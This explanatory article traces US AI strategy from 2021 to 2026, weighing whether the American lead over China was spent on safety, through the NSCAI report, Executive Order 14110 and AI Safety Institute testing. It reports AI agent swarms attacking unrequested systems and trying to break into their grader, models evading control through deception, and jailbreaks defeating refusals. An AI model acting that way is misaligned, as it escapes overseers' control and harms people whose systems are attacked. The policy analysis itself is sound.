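# How US government strategy used American AI leadership, 2021 to 2026

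## The argument that a lead buys time for safety

Between 2021 and 2026 the United States government made leadership in artificial intelligence (AI) a goal of national policy. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump both pursued it, and both saw China as the rival. Their tools included executive orders, a national security memorandum, export controls on computer chips and, in 2026, an accord with six AI companies. Officials gave different purposes for the lead, including military strength, economic growth and the power to write the world's rules for AI. Another proposed purpose was safety, on the view that a country can be careful only if it is well ahead of its rivals. The main question about the strategy is whether the government used its lead to be careful or treated it as a reason to drop rules and move faster.

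A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the best performance of its day. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Rule-makers use it as a rough proxy for a model's power, because more compute has generally meant better performance. An executive order is a president's binding instruction to federal agencies. A president can issue one, or revoke a predecessor's, without a vote in Congress. Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI safety on the first day of his second term, according to a client alert from the law firm Lathrop GPM.

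In this debate, "lead" can mean how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, usually measured in months, or an advantage in computing power, usually given as a ratio or a percentage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company that makes the Claude models, put the model lead at "at least several months" and cited a forecast that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as the American firm Nvidia in 2026. The argument that a lead allows time for safety is about the lead in models. Computing power matters to this argument because its advocates expect a large advantage in chips to keep American models ahead.

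### How the argument works

Suppose a developer has trained a model and wants six more months to test it. If the nearest rival is two months behind, the rival will have a comparable model on the market four months before the tests end. If the rival is eighteen months behind, the developer can finish the tests, release the model and still be a year ahead. The same arithmetic applies to delaying a training run. In both cases, it assumes that the rival does not speed up in the meantime.

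Anthropic said that when the lead is close to zero, companies feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. The company wanted the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months in model capability by 2028, which it said would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules and norms.

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar case two years earlier in the essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought that reliably controlling AI systems much smarter than people was an unsolved but solvable technical problem. But he also expected a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up the building of better AI, and warned that things could easily go wrong during it. He argued that a healthy lead would be decisive for safety, because a country with a rival close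 behind would have very little slack when it needed some.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that democracies could slow autocracies' AI development by denying them advanced chips and the machines that make them. This would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully while still moving fast enough to win comfortably. He thought the delay would last a few years at most, because China would eventually make its own chips.

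Companies usually decide whether to hold back their own models, and an American company eighteen months ahead of every Chinese developer may be only weeks ahead of another American one. The national lead over China gives that company no extra time unless its domestic competitors hold back too. Amodei therefore wanted a common legal framework for companies within democracies, alongside the chip controls.

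The extra time also has to be useful for safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that calls for a slowdown in 2023 had made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling more capable ones. But by September 2026, he thought researchers could learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed "pacing", which means deliberately running frontier development below its maximum speed, without halting training, so that safety work can keep up.

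The last step in the argument is that a democracy is the country most likely to use the time well. Anthropic offered some evidence. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tested models using a common technique for getting around their refusals. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a large difference in company practice, but it has little bearing on whether a democratic government would accept a delay. Most of Anthropic's case for a democratic lead concerns power. It argues that an authoritarian state with the best AI could automate surveillance and repression that now depend on human enforcers, which could be true even if democracies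 didn't go slowly.

### Having time and using it

None of these steps requires anyone to stop and test. In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which would probably not be the case if developers were using much of it to delay. In the paper, Anthropic recommended tighter chip controls, action against Chinese firms that copy American models by harvesting their answers, and promotion of American AI exports. None of these would require an American developer to hold back a model. Amodei made his own call for pacing four months after the paper.

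Commercial pressure and slow legislation are strong reasons a lead might not be used for safety. Amodei wrote that with trillions of dollars a year at stake, even simple measures struggle to get through. Karpf (2026) made a related point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Amodei's company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for restraint. Legislatures are also slow compared with AI progress, and Congress can easily take all of a twelve-month lead to hold hearings. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei noted that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier and now write most of the software at the big AI developers.

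Fear of losing the lead is probably the harder obstacle, because it can justify moving fast however large the lead is. When Amodei and other company heads called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump refused. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Trump saw AI leadership as a central contest with China and wanted minimal regulation to keep American dominance. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the country would lose its competitive edge under a moratorium, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*. Neither position specifies how many months of lead would make a slowdown acceptable. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) pressed Amodei on the same vagueness, asking which capabilities he meant, how large a lead, and for how long. Without an answer, a government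 can keep building its lead indefinitely and never use it to slow down.

Some critics think the pursuit of a lead is itself harmful. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a contest between nations helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner claimed only to describe. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that humanity repeatedly failed to remove grave threats in the twentieth century because defending the nation took priority over defending the species. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) conceded a smaller version of this point about companies, acknowledging that being ahead gives a careful developer more influence over the others but also accelerates the field.

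Defenders of the argument can reply that a lead is necessary even if it is not sufficient. Amodei wrote that if companies in democracies all stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. Bauschard, who doubts much of his case, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues. The reply is fair, but it defends a weaker claim than the original, which is that a lead makes caution easier. Whether governments and companies then act cautiously is up to them, and the evidence for that is what they did.

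### Two kinds of caution

Official texts often use "safety", "security" and "risk" for two different worries. One is about what people may do with AI, such as a rival state gaining the advantage or criminals using a model to mount cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The other is that AI systems themselves may act against their developers' intentions and escape their control.

Amodei lists loss of control and misuse as separate risks. In the second part of his essay, he writes that misuse depends on the safeguards developers build into a model and how they test them. Loss of control, he writes, depends on how carefully developers train the model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. His example of loss of control is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer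 systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei worried that a more capable swarm with the same tendencies could do catastrophic damage.

The distinction matters because the two worries can lead to opposite policies. A longer lead protects against a rival, so going faster can be prudent, but going faster is also much of the danger when the worry is loss of control. In June 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" for America on AI. An official who holds that view can sincerely defend speed as caution. Bauschard found a contradiction in assuming that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source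 of national strength.

Some measures help protect against both people who would misuse AI and models that their developers can't control. For example, testing whether a model can break into computer networks is useful whether the attacker is a criminal using the model or the model acting on its own. Chip controls may slow a Chinese developer, but they don't help American developers control their own models.

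### Five questions to ask of each policy

A government can praise caution without spending any of its lead on it. Five questions help to separate the two.

1. *Did the government accept a delay in development or release?* This is the most direct sign, since the lead consists of time. The delay may be short, but it has to change when somebody trains or releases a model.

2. *Did it bind developers?* A company with domestic competitors has good reason not to slow down alone, and it can abandon a voluntary promise when the promise becomes expensive. The accord of September 2026, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, was voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police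 yourselves."

3. *Did it pay for safety research or testing?* Extra months are worth little without people and money to use them. It also matters which danger the money went to, since a budget for stopping foreign hackers may contain nothing for research on control.

4. *Did it offer a rival mutual restraint?* If both sides slow down equally, the delay costs neither of them its position. The difficulty is that the side behind may see such an offer as a way to keep it there. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. The Chinese experts whom Qi quoted saw both American camps, those for slowing down and those against, as trying to contain China.

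5. *Did officials give the lead as a reason to refuse or remove rules?* Here a yes counts against the claim that they spent the lead on caution. The rules in question may be federal or state ones. Washington can remove state rules through preemption, which is federal action that overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject.

The answers can't be combined into a single score, because a government might fund testing and repeal rules in the same month. Even if every answer is no, that doesn't prove officials were reckless. Someone who thinks that a Chinese lead is the gravest danger, or that loss of control is unlikely, has a coherent reason to keep the whole lead rather than use any of it for safety.

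### Timeline

| Date | Document or event |
|---|---|
| March 2021 | The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress created, publishes its final report |
| October 2022 | The Commerce Department restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chip-making machines to China |
| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI safety |
| October 2024 | Biden issues a national security memorandum on AI |
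| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American leadership in AI, which calls for an action plan |
| July 2025 | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump signs an order directing federal challenges to state AI laws |
| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic publishes *2028* |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order creating a voluntary framework for government access to frontier models before release |
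| September 2026 | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* |
| September 2026 | The White House announces steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China |
| 29 September 2026 | Trump and six AI companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| November 2026 | Amodei publishes an outline for a law on frontier AI |

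## The 2021 National Security Commission report

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence bill to review advances in AI and recommend policy. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose its 15 members, according to The Washington Times (2021). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Four other members held senior posts at large technology companies: Safra Catz at Oracle, Andrew Jassy at Amazon Web Services, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft and Andrew Moore at Google.

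The law told the commission to consider global competition, research, risks and ethics, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. In *Letter from the Executive Director*, Ylli Bajraktari described the mission from Congress as maintaining the American advantage in AI. Neither description included considering whether the country could use some of that advantage to develop AI more slowly. The commissioners approved a 756-page final report on 1 March 2021.

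### A lead already at risk

NSCAI's *Final Report* stated that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States as the world's AI leader in the next decade if trends did not change. It also warned that the American armed forces could lose their technical advantage within a decade unless they adopted AI faster. Schmidt and Work's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* called China "an AI peer in many areas" and a leader in some applications. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), Schmidt said at the meeting to approve the report that the United States was ahead but China was catching up, and he doubted that China would let the US lead grow much.

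The commission's idea of a lead was broader than the one in later debates about frontier models. It included research, skilled workers, chips, commercial products and how quickly the military adopted AI. The commission also framed its warning in terms of a decade rather than a gap in months.

The commission measured progress in chipmaking with a more definite unit, generations of manufacturing technology. In remarks that the consultancy WestExec reproduced, Work said that the United States was two generations ahead of China in advanced hardware but "110 miles away" from being perhaps two generations behind. He meant the distance between China and Taiwan, where a single plant made most of the world's most advanced chips.

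In the commission's account, the United States could not give up any of its lead for safety. The forecast that a rival might catch up in ten years doesn't quite prove this, since a developer could still take six months to test a model. But the commission also believed that advances in AI "build on themselves" and strongly favour whoever moves first, which would make the effects of an early delay grow over time.

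### What the commission wanted to buy

| Proposal | Size | Target date |
|---|---|---|
| Make the military and intelligence agencies "AI-ready" | Common digital infrastructure, trained staff, faster purchasing | 2025 |
| Raise federal spending on non-defence AI research | From about $1 billion to $32 billion a year | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Raise Defense Department spending on AI research | $8 billion a year | 2025 |
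| Create a National Technology Foundation to turn research into working technology | About $20 billion a year | Fiscal year 2026 |
| Fund 30 more national AI research institutes | $600 million in total | Fiscal years 2022 to 2024 |
| Rebuild American chip manufacturing | Perhaps $35 billion | None given |
| Stay ahead of China in chipmaking | At least two generations | Standing goal |

The $32 billion target came from doubling a $1 billion budget every year for five years. NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021) argued that federal money was needed because professors and graduate students were leaving universities for industry, and technical and ethical standards were falling behind the technology. The defence target, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported, brings the two annual research budgets to $40 billion. Schmidt and Work called $40 billion a "modest down payment"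 on future breakthroughs and expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years.

### Safety as a condition of adoption

The commission took the phrase "justified confidence" from an international engineering standard. It means that people need good grounds for relying on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* said that current systems were brittle at the edges of their competence, that those edges were hard to predict, and that attackers could exploit them. It said the usual tests for military equipment could not give enough assurance, so the government would need an entirely new type of testing.

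The commission wanted this work done mainly to encourage AI adoption. It wrote that if AI systems often failed or behaved unpredictably, officials and operators would avoid them, Congress would stop funding them and the public would turn against them. The commission also thought refusing to use AI was dangerous, because people could not keep up with AI-enabled cyberattacks, drone swarms or missiles without machines to help them.

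The commission argued that safety helps a country get ahead, which is almost the reverse of Anthropic and Amodei's later argument that being ahead makes room for safety. It recommended more research on testing, monitoring of systems in use, a review process for the riskiest ones, and a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every national security agency and branch of the armed forces. At the time, only the Defense Department had such an official.

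This argument is useful because it gives people who want speed a reason to pay for testing. But it supports testing only until users are willing to accept a system, and the commission noted that people sometimes trust machines too much. A system that works well every day could win everyone's confidence before failing once, catastrophically. Fear of losing also lowers the standard. In its chapter on weapons, the commission warned that competition could push states to field untested systems and leave less time for human oversight, though it was mostly thinking of Russia and China.

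In *Upholding Democratic Values*, the commission wrote that security agencies must keep the ability to use AI, and that public trust would depend on assurance that they respected privacy and civil rights. It recommended more openness about government AI, stronger oversight, and ways for people to challenge decisions affecting them. It acknowledged that facial recognition and similar tools might be outpacing the rules for their use, but declined to "draw all of the lines" on what agencies may do.

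Critics wanted stronger protections. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union said the commission should have insisted on civil rights protections before agencies deployed the systems widely, according to VentureBeat. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that the commission paid "lip service" to democratic values and made no specific recommendations to Congress for protecting individuals. This is overstated, because the commission did ask Congress to require civil rights reports on new government AI systems. But such a requirement does not stop an agency from using a system, and EPIC had asked for binding limits.

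### Autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* argued that properly designed and tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander or operator authorised their use. Once someone had authorised an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could complete the remaining steps by itself, though humans would check it more often in a city than under the sea.

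The commission trusted the Defense Department's existing procedures to keep lethal autonomous weapons safe and lawful. Under a 2012 directive, senior officials had to approve such a weapon before development began and again before the armed forces received it. The commission found little evidence that Russia or China had similar procedures.

It gave three reasons against a treaty:

- After years of talks at the United Nations, governments still had no agreed definition of an autonomous weapon.
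- Nobody could verify compliance without inspecting the code inside other countries' weapons, which governments would be unlikely to allow.
- Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a ban would mainly restrain the United States and its allies.

The commission left open regulating specific types of weapon later if an agreement could be verified, and it recommended research on how to verify one.

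Campaigners were not persuaded. The Next Web (2021) reported that about 30 countries supported a ban at the time. A critique in Just Security argued that unpredictable weapons complicate a commander's legal judgements and may speed up decisions beyond human control. It also pointed out that the commission's own reasoning about cities implied that tighter limits were needed.

The commission was much firmer on nuclear weapons. It wanted the United States to state publicly that only humans can authorise their use, and to press Russia and China to say the same. AI could still help with tasks such as early warning. Nobody could verify these pledges either, but the commission thought they would make each country less afraid that another was automating its launch decisions, and so less tempted to automate its own. If Russia and China refused, it wanted an international campaign to condemn them.

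The commission rejected a weapons ban partly because it was unverifiable, yet recommended a pledge to keep nuclear launch under human control, which was also unverifiable. This was probably because the pledge matched existing American policy and required no concession, whereas the ban would have taken away something the armed forces wanted.

The commission also proposed talks with both rivals about how AI might turn a crisis into a war. The talks could lead to an agreement on the behaviour of autonomous military systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, or to "tripwires" that stop machines from escalating a conflict without human approval. Human control of nuclear weapons later became a focus of American efforts to hold nuclear stability talks with China. The John Quincy Adams Society (2025) described this as a modest but significant way into wider arms control.

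### What Congress and agencies adopted

Congress adopted some recommendations from the commission's interim reports in the defence act for fiscal year 2021, before the final report came out, according to McGuireWoods. National Defense University (2022) counted 20 AI provisions in that act. These provisions included the National AI Initiative Act, which created a White House body to coordinate AI research, gave the research institutes a legal basis and authorised more research funding at four agencies. In September 2021 the commission wrote on Twitter that its work had inspired hundreds of bills, some of them already law.

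The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023), a study of how the armed forces test AI, also took up the commission's call for new testing methods. The commission had recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking machines before the controls of October 2022.

Congress did not provide most of the money the commission called for. The government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025, according to *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank. That was roughly triple the 2020 level but only about a fifth of the $16 billion the commission had scheduled for that year. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP 2024), which Schmidt, Work and Bajraktari set up as a private successor to the commission, complained that this gap threatened American technological dominance.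 Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

### The members' stake in the spending

Several commissioners worked for companies that could profit from the spending they recommended. Winters noted that Google, Oracle and Amazon regularly compete for defence contracts. Schmidt had personal investments too, including an early stake in Rebellion Defense, which sells AI to the military. His financial disclosure ran to 38 pages. CNBC reported that he made a handful of direct investments in AI start-ups while he was chair, and quoted a critic who called this "absolutely a conflict of interest". It found no indication that he had broken any rules, and noted that Congress had designed the commission as an outside group of industry participants.

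The commission's secrecy made the problem worse. It refused to open its meetings and records until EPIC sued and a court ordered it to. Nextgov's *Lawmakers, Experts, Industry Highlight Need for Ethics* (2021) quoted a critic, Davisson, as saying the commission should have included more people from human rights groups and civil society.

Horvitz replied that the commission had consulted civil society groups and academics, and that he had abstained from work on recommendations about the government's relations with the private sector. VentureBeat reported that he and Moore abstained on two chapters, including the one on research funding. Another commissioner, Steve Chien of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, said the country needed industry, universities and small businesses. WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021) reported that most of the companies avoided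 the question.

The abstentions deal with only part of the objection, because a commissioner's company could gain from the whole case for urgency, including the warnings about China, as well as from the chapters on funding. But some of the advice did not obviously suit the largest companies. Schmidt and Work worried that only a few big firms would be able to make the main breakthroughs, and the commission wanted public computing resources so that others could compete.

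### The five questions

The commission's overall aim was to get AI into use faster, and it proposed no slowdown in AI development. It did support approval procedures for autonomous weapons and reviews of high-risk government systems, which could delay individual systems.

The commission could only advise, so it could not impose binding rules on developers. It aimed its safety advice at the agencies that would buy and use AI, so companies would have felt the effects mainly as government suppliers.

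*Money for safety.* The commission did ask for safety research funding. Its research priorities included testing, risk assessment and better ways to "explore, predict, and control" the behaviour of AI systems, which comes close to the later worry about loss of control. The same list included more general AI and more autonomous systems, so the money would also have sped up the technology. Total funding was far below the target, which left much less for safety research.

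The report proposed mutual restraint on the use of AI in nuclear launch decisions. It also proposed military talks with Russia and China, a step toward such restraint. Neither proposal would have limited how fast any country developed AI.

The commission rejected a weapons treaty partly because the treaty would hold back the United States more than its rivals. At home, it asked for more oversight of government AI and did not use the race with China as a reason to repeal protections. Its successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), was less friendly to regulation. Winters reported that by April 2022 SCSP had published a blog post attributing protective AI rules to "FOMO" (fear of missing out) and "virtue signaling".

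## The 2023 executive order on AI

The commission had aimed its safety advice at the agencies that buy AI, but in 2023 the Biden administration turned to the companies that build it, at first asking only for promises. On 21 July, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to eight commitments, which the White House set out in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The most important for frontier models was "red-teaming", or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws, before each major release. The companies would do this partly with outside experts and look for dangers such as help with biological weapons, skill at cyberattacks and a model's ability to copy itself.

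They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. They agreed to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could use to run the model. The other commitments covered labels for AI-generated images and audio, public reports on each model's abilities and limits, research on social harms, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

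The promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything already released, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 were exempt. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, agreed in its *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the commitments had to lead to binding regulation.

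In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 signatories had met each one. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

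The score for weight security probably exaggerates the failure. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements secret. Some signatories also hardly develop models of their own. But the White House had set up no way to check compliance, so outsiders could not tell whether a company had quietly kept its promise or ignored it.

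### How Biden joined leadership to safety

On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead", and that this leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes". In his account, it also meant inventing the safeguards needed to use the technology responsibly and promoting them abroad.

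Biden treated safeguards as one of the areas in which the United States should lead. By that definition, the country could extend its lead by writing better safety tests, without delaying any model. Amodei later made a different argument, that a lead gives a country time to be careful.

The order ran to 36 pages and covered safety, workers, civil rights, consumers, privacy and skilled immigration. Most of its instructions went to federal agencies, and one called for a separate memorandum on AI in national security. In *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), a CSIS interview with the first director of the AI Safety Institute, the think tank's Gregory Allen said the order did little to regulate AI development and named one requirement on industry, a duty to report.

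### The duty to report

Biden based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents make sure American industry can supply the country's defence. It lets a president demand information from companies, including for studies of what industry can produce. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, already surveyed industries this way.

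1. *Who had to report.* The duty fell on companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the same learned numbers as the weights) that could seriously threaten security. Biden's examples were models that help non-experts make biological weapons, automate cyberattacks or evade human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model.

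2. *Where the line was.* The order set the line in training compute, because nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. Until the Commerce Department set its own conditions, the duty applied above 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genetic code, the line was 10^23, a thousandth as much.

3. *What they had to report.* Companies had to describe current and planned training, and say who owned the weights and how they protected both from theft or tampering. They also had to hand over red-team results and explain what they had done about them.

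4. *Computing clusters.* Anyone who acquired or owned a group of linked machines capable of 10^20 operations a second had to report where it was and how powerful it was.

5. *When.* The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the duty. It sent companies a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the deadline.

In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would notify the bureau every quarter of any training run above 10^26 operations, including runs planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The bureau intended to cover biological models in a separate survey.

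Biden had presented the reporting duty as a safety measure, but its legal basis meant that the bureau had to justify it largely as a way to help the defence industry get good AI. The bureau argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software would need these models to stay competitive, so the government had to know how many existed, whether they were reliable and secure, and whether it should "stimulate development" of more. It also wanted to prepare for enemies who might use such models to make weapons. The same test results could serve both safety and the needs of the defence industry.

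### Working out which models crossed the line

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of a model and the amount of data. For most language models, a good approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. To process one token, the model does one multiplication and one addition with each parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, or about 4 more operations per parameter. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters count.

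Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The training takes an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 operations, a little under half the reporting threshold. If the company trains the same model on 40 trillion tokens, the estimate rises to 1.2 × 10^26 and it has to report.

| Hypothetical model | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Line | Report? |
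|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 500 billion | 15 trillion | 4.5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| Same model, more text | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | 10^26 | Yes |
| Biological model | 20 billion | 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^23 | 10^23 | Yes |

The bureau specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A developer who counted the pair as one would get 6 × 10^25 for the second model, too low for the duty to apply.

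The reporting threshold for clusters is consistent with the one for models. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations a second at its full theoretical speed would take a million seconds, or 11.6 days, to reach 10^26 operations. Real training runs fall well short of that speed. At 40% of it, a cluster just big enough to report could train a reportable model in about 29 days.

Biden had set the compute threshold to cover the next generation of models. The bureau wrote in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, told CSIS that most models on the market, including GPT-4, had used up to about 10^25 operations. She said smaller models were improving in surprising ways, so her institute would look at any model with a substantial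 jump in abilities, whatever its compute. The Commerce Department could have changed the threshold to cover efficient models, but compute would still have been a rough guide to danger.

### What developers remained free to do

Biden did not require a licence to train or release a model, and he gave no official the power to stop a release. He also did not order a pause, although a well-known open letter had called for one. When Allen asked Kelly about people who thought safety meant slowing down, she answered that safety promotes trust, trust promotes adoption, and adoption drives innovation. The commission had made a similar argument in 2021.

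If a company's tests showed that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the order required it to report the result and any precautions it had taken, but the company could still release the model. Under the proposed schedule, the report might have come after the release. A company that tested and released a model in June could have notified the bureau in mid-July, received the bureau's questions and sent the results in August.

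The duty still had some value because six months' notice of a large training run would have given officials time to ask questions, put pressure on the company or go to Congress. Without the duty, they would have depended on whatever a company chose to tell them.

### The AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, according to WKGC's *US Establishes AI Safety Institute to Lead Efforts on Trustworthy AI* (2023). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. It was to test the most advanced models, write guidance for developers and do safety research. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training models on human judgements of their answers, became its head of AI safety.

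The US AI Safety Institute was small, with around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding, and had no regulatory powers, according to Araujo, Fort and Guest's *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). NIST's budget fell by more than 10% in the year it received that money, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025). The British government started its own institute with £100 million, more than ten times as much, according to IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*. The difference in yearly funding is less certain, because Araujo and colleagues list the British money as lasting until 2030, while Allen put British spending at £50 million a year.

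In July 2024 the institute published voluntary draft guidance on preventing the misuse of advanced models, with seven objectives and 21 recommended practices. Allen suggested that a bank choosing an AI supplier might ask whether the supplier followed the guidance, which would give suppliers some commercial reason to follow it.

The institute also needed the companies' consent to test their models. On 29 August 2024 it announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). Jackson (2024) noted that the agreements were not legally binding (*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

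Two sets of published results followed before Biden left office, both from joint work with the British institute. The first concerned an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported these findings from the American tests:

- On 40 public hacking challenges the model solved 32.5%, compared with 35% for the best of the earlier models used for comparison.
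- On biology research questions it did about as well as the earlier models and mostly worse than human experts. With access to specialist software, it sometimes beat the experts.
- On tasks that involved improving other AI models, it achieved on average 57% of the best improvement that people had managed, up from 48% for the best earlier model.
- Publicly known tricks for getting round a model's refusals worked in most cases.

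The testers gave Anthropic their findings before it released the model on 22 October 2024, and the findings became public on 19 November. Anthropic released the model despite its weak safeguards, and the testers noted that other companies' models had the same weakness.

The second set concerned OpenAI's o1, released in December. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the model ten attempts at each of the same 40 hacking challenges, and it solved 45% at least once, compared with 35% for the best earlier model. The testers had an early version that lacked some of the final safeguards, and some problems with using software tools may have lowered its scores. They warned against using the results to judge whether any system was "safe or appropriate for release".

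That warning was proper scientific caution, given the limited time and methods. It also shows that the testing was far from an approval process, since the institute measured what models could do and the companies decided whether to release them.

### Too much power, or too little

Republicans in Congress objected first to the order's use of a defence law. Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called this inconsistent because Biden had not used the law to speed up environmental permits for chip factories, according to Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023). According to a U.S. House of Representatives transcript of a March 2024 hearing, Representative Nancy Mace said that the country was not at war and that AI was not a temporary emergency, so the new powers had no natural end. She called the policy "quite frankly, illegal"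 and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states.

Huddleston (2024), of the libertarian Cato Institute, told the same hearing that such authority is hard to take back once a president claims it, and that nobody should assume only people who share their views will use it.

When Representative Jay Obernolte questioned Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in June 2024, she said little in response to the legal objection beyond pointing to other uses of the act, such as semiconductors, according to *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), published by a critic, Americans for Prosperity Foundation. The bureau made a better case in its September notice. The act expressly allows the government to collect information for studies of the industrial base, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security. A model's reliability and security against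 hackers also affect whether the armed forces can use it. Mace's point about the missing end date is harder to answer, because quarterly reports with no time limit look more like regulation than like a study.

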